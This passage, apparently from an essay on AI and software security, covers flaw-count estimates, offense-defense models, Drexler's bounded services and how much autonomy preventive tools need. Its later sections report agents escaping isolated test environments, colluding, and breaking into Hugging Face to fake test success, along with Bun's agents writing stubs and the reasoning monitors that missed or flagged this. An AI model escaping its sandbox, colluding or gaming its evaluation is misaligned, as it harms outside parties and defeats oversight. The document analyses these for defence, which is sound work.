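Looking for flaws is more worthwhile when rediscovery is common, because defenders are then more likely to find the flaws that attackers would find. Frequent rediscovery also makes it more dangerous to leave a reported flaw unfixed. By November 2026, maintainers had about 4,500 unpatched reports from Anthropic. An attacker with a similar model could find many of the same flaws without seeing the reports.

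### Estimating how many flaws remain

The formula for counting fish in a lake, *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*, can also estimate the total number of flaws, *N*. Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of flaws that two searches found, and *m* is the number that both found. The formula assumes that the first search found the same share of all flaws as it did of the flaws the second search found.

Big Sleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37. With these counts, the two overlap figures from Groß give estimated totals of 54 and 104. The higher total depends on reading the 25% overlap as a share of all the flaws the two tools found. If it is a share of Fuzzilli's flaws alone, the number found by both tools, *m*, is about 9 and the estimated total rises to 180.

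Comparing the results of two tools can also underestimate how many flaws remain if the tools search in similar ways. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, 50 easy and 50 hard, and two similar tools each find 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each tool finds 45 flaws, and on average 32.5 of these are found by both. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimated total of 45 × 45 ÷ 32.5, or about 62. The tools have found 57.5 different flaws between them, so a defender would expect about five more, but more than 42 remain, most of them hard.

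Tools with opposite strengths cause the opposite mistake, an estimate that is too high. If a program has 100 flaws, and one tool finds 80% of the first 50 and 10% of the other 50 while a second tool does the reverse, only eight flaws are found by both. The estimated total is then 253.

Both effects probably apply to Big Sleep and Fuzzilli, since some flaws are easy for any tool to find and others suit only a fuzzer or only a model. None of the three totals is reliable enough to show how close V8 is to running out of flaws. Two scans by the same model would give an even less reliable estimate, because a large overlap might only mean that both scans missed the same flaws.

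### Why more searching can help attackers first

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask what happens when attackers and defenders both search harder. They compare defence to a wall along a border. Half a wall gives much less than half the protection, because an invader can go through the gap, but a complete wall can stop the invasion.

In their model, a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. As long as neither side finds more than *N*, the expected number is:

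usable flaws = *A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*

With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker has on average 1.6 usable flaws if each side finds two, and 2.5 if each finds five. After that the number falls, reaching zero when both find all ten. Extra searching helps the attacker at first because the two sides tend to find different flaws, but later the defender has found so many that few are left to use.

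For simplicity, Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws, and that discoveries increase in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. They report that reasonable changes to these assumptions do not remove the basic pattern. If the two sides tend to find the same flaws, the defender benefits.

The model also counts a flaw as harmless as soon as the defender finds it. That is far from true for much open-source software. Suppose defenders fix only a share *f* of the flaws they find. The formula becomes *A* × (*N* − *fD*) ÷ *N*, and the attacker does much better:

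| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Usable if defenders fix all they find | Usable if they fix 80% | Usable if they fix 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 8.8 |

If attackers and defenders search with equal effort, the number of flaws attackers can use peaks when each side has found *N* ÷ 2*f* flaws, where *N* is the total number of flaws and *f* is the share of the flaws they find that defenders fix. If *f* is below one half, this is more than *N*, so attackers gain whenever both sides search more. More searching eventually helps defenders only if they fix more than half of the flaws they find.

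Maintainers had patched 12% of Anthropic's reports by November 2026. That share will probably rise, because many of the reports were recent. curl's maintainers did far better. Within about two weeks, they fixed 30 of the 41 mistakes that OSS Scanner had correctly identified, although most were not vulnerabilities. By this measure, more searching could already favour defenders at a project like curl, but add to the danger at one that cannot keep up with the reports.

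In the last row of the table, the project fixes 80% of its flaws but still leaves two for the attacker, and one may be enough. The table also omits machines that have not installed the fixes.

### Removing flaws that nobody has found

Translation from C into safe Rust instead reduces *N* itself. In a program with 100 vulnerabilities, half of them memory errors, a translation with 4% unsafe code would remove about 48, whether or not anyone had found them.

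Now suppose that attackers find half of whatever remains, and defenders find half but fix only 12% of those. Attackers end up with 47 usable flaws without translation and about 24 with it. To achieve a similar reduction by searching alone, defenders would have to find and fix about half of all the flaws, one report at a time. Translation is therefore most attractive where maintainers lack time for individual reports, provided that someone else can pay for the translation and test it.

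A translation may also reveal less to attackers than a series of patches does. A complete rewrite changes every line, so the changes don't single out the mistake the way a patch that adds one length check does. But anyone can compare how the old and new programs behave, as Google did when it found two flaws in giflib. Such a comparison may put people who still use the C version at greater risk.

Defenders still have to look for logic bugs, which survive a faithful translation, and for flaws in the C code that people use until the translation is ready.

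### New flaws in code that AI writes

Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the defender to win decisively if tools can find most flaws faster than new ones appear. AI affects both rates, because it can find flaws and also write code that contains new ones.

Suppose developers add 100 flaws a year and defenders remove a quarter of the existing ones each year. The number of flaws settles at 400, since a quarter of 400 is 100. If AI helps the developers write three times as much code of the same quality, the number rises towards 1,200. To keep it at 400, defenders would have to remove three quarters of the flaws every year. If half of the new flaws were memory errors and the developers wrote all new code in safe Rust, the number would settle at about 600 with defenders still removing a quarter a year.

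Flaw rates vary a lot, even in code written by people. In OpenBSD, Ozment and Schechter found 8.6 reported vulnerabilities per million lines in the original code, 33 per million in the code added in the next version, and none in the code added in a later one. The next version introduced OpenSSL and another security program, which probably attracted more scrutiny. A single flaw rate for AI-written code would hide similar differences between kinds of program, and would depend on how hard people had looked for flaws.

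About one in eight of the AI translations that Hassnain retested had a defect, but many of those defects produced wrong results without giving an attacker an obvious way in. Bun's rewrite introduced 19 known regressions and fixed 128 bugs.

The patches in 1Password's study are a harder test because the flaws were complex. If a team applied 100 such patches to different flaws without reviewing them, it would expect to remove about 48 flaws and add 4 or 5 (about 8 after allowing for an error that the graders often missed). The larger danger than these new flaws is that the team would believe it had fixed the other 52.

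### When the fix takes years

Some flaws are in a method that thousands of programs use, so correcting one program is not enough. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) reports that, while testing unreleased models, each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

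According to the statement, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US *post-quantum* standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers. Organisations can therefore move to those standards, but they must replace the old algorithms in their programs, devices and certificates, and make sure everyone they communicate with can use the new ones. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027.

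In the exposure-window model, such a move counts as an installation delay of months or years. Keeping the method secret postpones the start of the window, but perhaps not for long if another model can rediscover it. Two companies working separately had already found weaknesses, but outsiders cannot tell whether they found the same ones.

Fixing a weakness in encryption does not protect messages that an attacker has already copied. Suppose an organisation needs five years to change its encryption and its messages must stay secret for ten. If attackers can break the old method in eight years, they can read any messages they copied during the change while the contents still matter. The organisation would have to protect its most sensitive messages first, well before it finishes the change.

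### Forecasts for defence and attack

Tabarrok (2023) argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* that new technology usually leaves the balance between attack and defence much as it was. *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?* summarises the argument about computers. Attackers and defenders have both become far more capable, but attacks have not become more common relative to computer use. Tabarrok predicts the same may happen with AI.

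*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* finds the historical evidence less reassuring. Part of that evidence is a graph of deaths in conflict, which does not measure how easy it is to attack. A country may avoid war because its neighbours have no reason to invade, even if an invasion would succeed. The number of cyberattacks likewise depends on how many criminals there are and what they can earn. The reply still accepts that the lack of a long-term trend suggests some kind of stability.

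A long record of stability is also weak evidence about a sudden change. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is already measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. Dolan-Gavitt writes that the speed makes it hard even for XBOW to understand how security is changing.

Garfinkel and Dafoe made no firm prediction for the short term. More searching for flaws could favour attackers at first, but defenders would benefit if both sides' tools tended to find the same ones. They thought defenders could win in the long term if defenders' tools became good enough.

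The 2026 figures suggest that finding flaws is no longer the main obstacle for defenders. They also have to fix most of what they find and get the fixes installed. Hardening could outpace attack within a few years for a browser that updates itself every week, but it never will for a router whose manufacturer has stopped issuing updates. Better tools for finding flaws will mostly help the people attacking that router.

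## How much autonomy preventive tools need

An AI tool that can act without waiting for a person gets more done, but it can also do more damage when it goes wrong. Defenders therefore have to decide how much the tools that translate code, find vulnerabilities and patch them may do on their own.

### Drexler's case for separate services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argued that people could get the benefits of very advanced AI without building one all-purpose agent. Discussions of AI risk at the time often assumed a single system that improves itself, learns to do almost anything and acts in the world to reach its goals.

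His argument starts from the jobs people want AI to do, such as driving a car or proving a theorem. No single job needs every ability. When people want AI to do a new job, developers can build and test another system with help from AI, so the systems that do the jobs don't need to be able to change themselves. Together, many separate services could do whatever the all-purpose agent could, including developing new services.

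One of Drexler's examples is translation between human languages. A good translator needs to know a lot about the world, but its job is to turn one text into another and then stop. Its knowledge gives it no reason to do anything else. Translating C into Rust is a similar job.

Separate services also give people more ways to stay in control. Developers can limit what information a system receives, control what it keeps between jobs, and test each part separately. They can ask several systems for competing proposals and have others look for mistakes. Drexler stresses that such checks depend on using systems that differ from one another, because these are less likely to share a weakness or work together against their users.

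None of this rules out agents. In a talk that Effective Altruism (2018) published, Drexler described them as useful products for providing services. Big Sleep is an agent because it chooses its own steps while it searches for flaws, but it can still be a bounded service.

Drexler wanted defenders to prepare before dangerous systems existed. AI systems would play attacker and defender in design contests, and people would install the best defences and back them with plenty of resources. He was writing about protecting the world from superintelligent machines, but the reasoning also applies to ordinary software, since defenders can do most before anyone attacks.

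The plan works only if defenders get the new abilities first and have time to use them. Defenders with Claude Mythos Preview had only a few months' head start, and most of the flaws Anthropic reported were still unpatched in November 2026. Drexler accepted that AI services could help people who want to do harm, and that there is no clear line between a safe service and a dangerous agent.

### The case for autonomous agents

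The opposing view is that a contest with an adaptive opponent favours the side that can act without waiting for approval. An intruder who finds one route blocked tries another, so the defender can't plan every response in advance. Suppose a defender needs 50 steps to contain an intruder, and a person takes ten minutes to approve each one. Approval alone then takes more than eight hours. An agent that takes ten seconds per step and needs no approval finishes in about eight minutes.

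Autonomy may be even more useful to attackers than to defenders. A thief doesn't care which flaw lets them in or which company has it, so the agent's instructions can be as loose as "find something worth stealing". If the agent breaks something, the harm usually falls on the victim. Defenders have to keep their systems running, so they are more cautious about what they let an agent do.

Drexler agrees that speed matters in some contests, and he expects competition to push people into giving AI control of fast, tactical actions, as in missile defence and financial trading. But he thinks people will keep the larger decisions, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options. People can also approve fast responses in advance. For example, a company might authorise its software to disconnect any machine that starts copying the customer database. The software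 could then do so within a second, without waiting for further approval.

That works for attacks somebody has foreseen. With a new kind of attack, a person has to understand what is happening before choosing a response, and the intruder can use that time. The case for autonomy is therefore strongest during a live intrusion and much weaker for work that defenders do beforehand.

### Why prevention suits bounded services

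Code is easy to copy, so a preventive tool can work on a copy in an isolated environment. If the tool ruins the copy, the owner can delete it and start again. A tool that responds to an intrusion has to act on the system people are using.

Preventive work can usually wait for review. A hospital has to respond quickly to an intruder in its network, but it can keep using an old image library for another week while someone checks the translated version. Waiting is riskier once a flaw is public, but a day's review adds little risk if the flaw has gone unnoticed for ten years.

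Defenders can also test the result before relying on it. They can run a translation alongside the original program, or check that a patched program handles the input that used to crash it. A team responding to a live intrusion cannot rerun it to see which response works best.

Finding flaws before release is a further advantage. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw Big Sleep found before they released the affected code, so there was "no scope for attackers to compete", as Google Project Zero put it. This advantage applies only to new code. If code has been in use for years, attackers have had just as long to look for its flaws.

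### Pressure to give the tools more freedom

A vulnerability finder such as Big Sleep would be of little use if it had to ask permission before every step. A person who followed its reasoning closely enough to approve each command could have done much of the search themselves. But a tool doesn't always need the freedom to choose its own steps. Fuzzilli, which follows a programmed procedure, was only slightly behind Big Sleep in Google's comparison.

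Translation tools can work with less autonomy, as Intel's IDEAS does. Arvinte and Cornelius restricted the model mainly to avoid wasted work and repeated rewriting, so that a developer could follow the translation as it grew. To repair their translation of Git, however, they used a coding agent that could search all of the code, while a developer guided it and read its reasoning carefully.

Large projects produce more code than people can read. Anthropic's migration guide advises teams to "review loop results, not code", meaning that people look for patterns in the mistakes and improve the instructions, while agents correct individual lines. The guide describes how Mike Krieger of Anthropic moved a Python program to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. Claude then wrote its own test suite for the new version and ran it four nights in a row, fixing whatever failed.

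This may be reasonable for an internal tool, where colleagues will notice and report most mistakes. It is a bigger risk for an encryption library, because users may not notice a security mistake until someone exploits it. If the same model writes the code and the tests, it may misunderstand a requirement the same way in both.

Patching is moving in the same direction. Google has connected OSS-Fuzz to CodeMender, so maintainers can receive a proposed fix along with the report of a flaw, though they still have to check it. As backlogs grow, some projects will be tempted to accept patches as soon as they pass the automatic tests, even though some of those patches will be wrong.

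Installing patches is often the slowest step, and it needs very little autonomy. A browser can update itself without asking its user, but the updater only installs what the developers have approved, so one careful review can protect millions of machines. If an agent wrote a different patch for each machine and installed it immediately, someone would have to review millions of patches or let them run unreviewed.

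### Five tools compared

The table arranges five tools roughly from least to most freedom.

| Tool | What it decides | What it can run | What it can change | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEAS translator | How to write a given piece of C in Rust | Nothing | Nothing directly; other software inserts its answer | Compiler and any available tests |
| IDEAS test writer | Which tests to write and when to stop | Commands in an isolated environment | Files for one project | Tools that detect undefined behaviour and measure coverage |
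| Big Sleep | Where to search and what to test | The program, in a debugger | Its own test inputs | A reproducible crash; the team reported the SQLite flaw, but an automatic system files reports on Chrome |
| CodeMender | The cause of a flaw and how to fix it | The program and testing tools | The code it is repairing | Automatic checks, then human review |
| Bun's agents | How to translate files and fix errors | The compiler and tests, at certain stages | The shared code of the new version | Two AI reviewers per change, then the full test suite |

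Google DeepMind (2025) designed the launch version of CodeMender to show reviewers only patches that had already passed its automatic checks.

Even the IDEAS translator needs isolation. The model can't run code, but IDEAS runs the model's code to test the new program, so a harmful translation could do damage on the test machine before anyone has read it.

Bun's agents show why instructions alone are a poor limit. About two minutes into the main translation, they started to disrupt each other's work. One set aside changes not yet saved to the project's history, another restored such changes, and a third ran a command that discards them. Sumner got the work going again by telling the agents to stop using such commands.

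The test suite caused a harder problem. Some of its tests start about 10,000 processes or write gigabytes of data, and Sumner concluded that the agents needed "stronger isolation than 'please'". He used the operating system to limit their memory and processor time, but the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times. This harmed no one outside the project, but the agents caused these problems while doing what Sumner asked.

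### The Hugging Face break-in

A much more serious failure happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each task was narrow, requiring the agent to exploit a specified flaw in a specified program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately in isolated environments, but many got out, and some broke into Hugging Face's systems.

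METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had six days at OpenAI to examine over a thousand very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI to analyse them, so some details are uncertain.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many had been given tasks that were impossible because the specified flaw could not be exploited. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. The agents broke in to find out how the test was scored so that they could fake a success. This did not improve their scores, because OpenAI's version of the test did not have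 the check they were trying to get past.

Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. METR found that they joined because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help one another. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then took a message from another agent as permission. A few agents refused to take part.

The incident shows that a narrow task does little to restrain a capable agent. The task defined what counted as success, but the agents looked for other ways to achieve it. Checking their final answers would not have prevented the harm, because the agents caused it before submitting any. Prevention depended on limiting what they could reach. OpenAI had tested those limits, but the agents found flaws that nobody knew about.

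Two of Drexler's controls also failed. Each agent was supposed to start afresh, but the messages outlasted the agents that wrote them, so later agents could continue the work. Drexler had also recommended a variety of independent systems, partly to prevent collusion, but most of the agents were copies of a few models, and many had the same reason to cheat. The incident supports his warning about identical systems, but it also shows how hard it is to keep services separate in practice.

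Not every preventive tool is likely to behave this way. OpenAI was testing the models' ability to attack, and had left out safeguards that its customers' versions have. In a later test, OpenAI found that its usual instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise the systems around them. A heavily used service could still have regular failures. If one run in 20 went wrong without the safeguards and one in 2,000 went wrong with them, a service that ran 10,000 times a day would still have about five failures a day.

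Monitoring could have stopped the agents earlier. According to OpenAI, its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had improved the system with this incident in mind, so it might do less well against a new kind of incident. People also have to act on the alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. One team had already seen agents exchanging messages in late May.

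Preventive tools can get impossible tasks too. A vulnerability finder may search a program with no serious flaws left, or a patching tool may receive a false report. The stubs that Bun's agents wrote were a much milder way of faking success. Tools therefore need an acceptable way to fail. IDEAS, for example, hands over an unfinished translation. OpenAI is now training its models to report a broken task, ask for help or stop safely.

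### What prevention leaves to response

Hugging Face also used AI to respond to the attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model helped pick out the warning signs from routine activity. Other AI agents then analysed a log of more than 17,000 events and worked out, in hours instead of the usual days, what the intruders had done and which passwords and other credentials were at risk.

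These were fairly bounded tasks. The agents read a log and produced an analysis that people could use to close the flaws, rebuild the affected machines and replace the credentials. Hugging Face had first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers, and advises other defenders to have such a model ready before they need it.

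The intruders spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. Someone alerted within minutes might have had time to contain them, and Hugging Face has since changed its system to send serious alerts that quickly on any day of the week. A faster attack would leave less time. For the most severe alerts about its own models, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases.

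Defenders can respond quickly by letting an agent shut systems down, without giving it wider autonomy. If the alarm is false, the owner may lose an hour's work, but an agent that is free to pursue an intruder across other people's systems could repeat what happened to Hugging Face. Automatic shutdown is harder to accept, though, in a hospital or a power station.

Removing flaws beforehand makes these measures necessary less often, but not in proportion to the number of flaws removed. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of finding and exploiting each flaw in a system, independently of the others. With 20 flaws, the chance that at least one attack works is 99%. Removing half of them lowers it only to 89%, and removing 18 lowers it to 36%. An organisation that fixes half its flaws therefore still needs almost as much protection against intruders as before. It can expect far fewer emergencies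 if it fixes nearly all of them.

Prevention also does little to stop an intruder who is already inside or has a stolen password, or to protect a system that nobody can patch. An automatic rule can block some attacks on such a system, but the flaw remains, and an attacker who finds a way around the rule can still exploit it.
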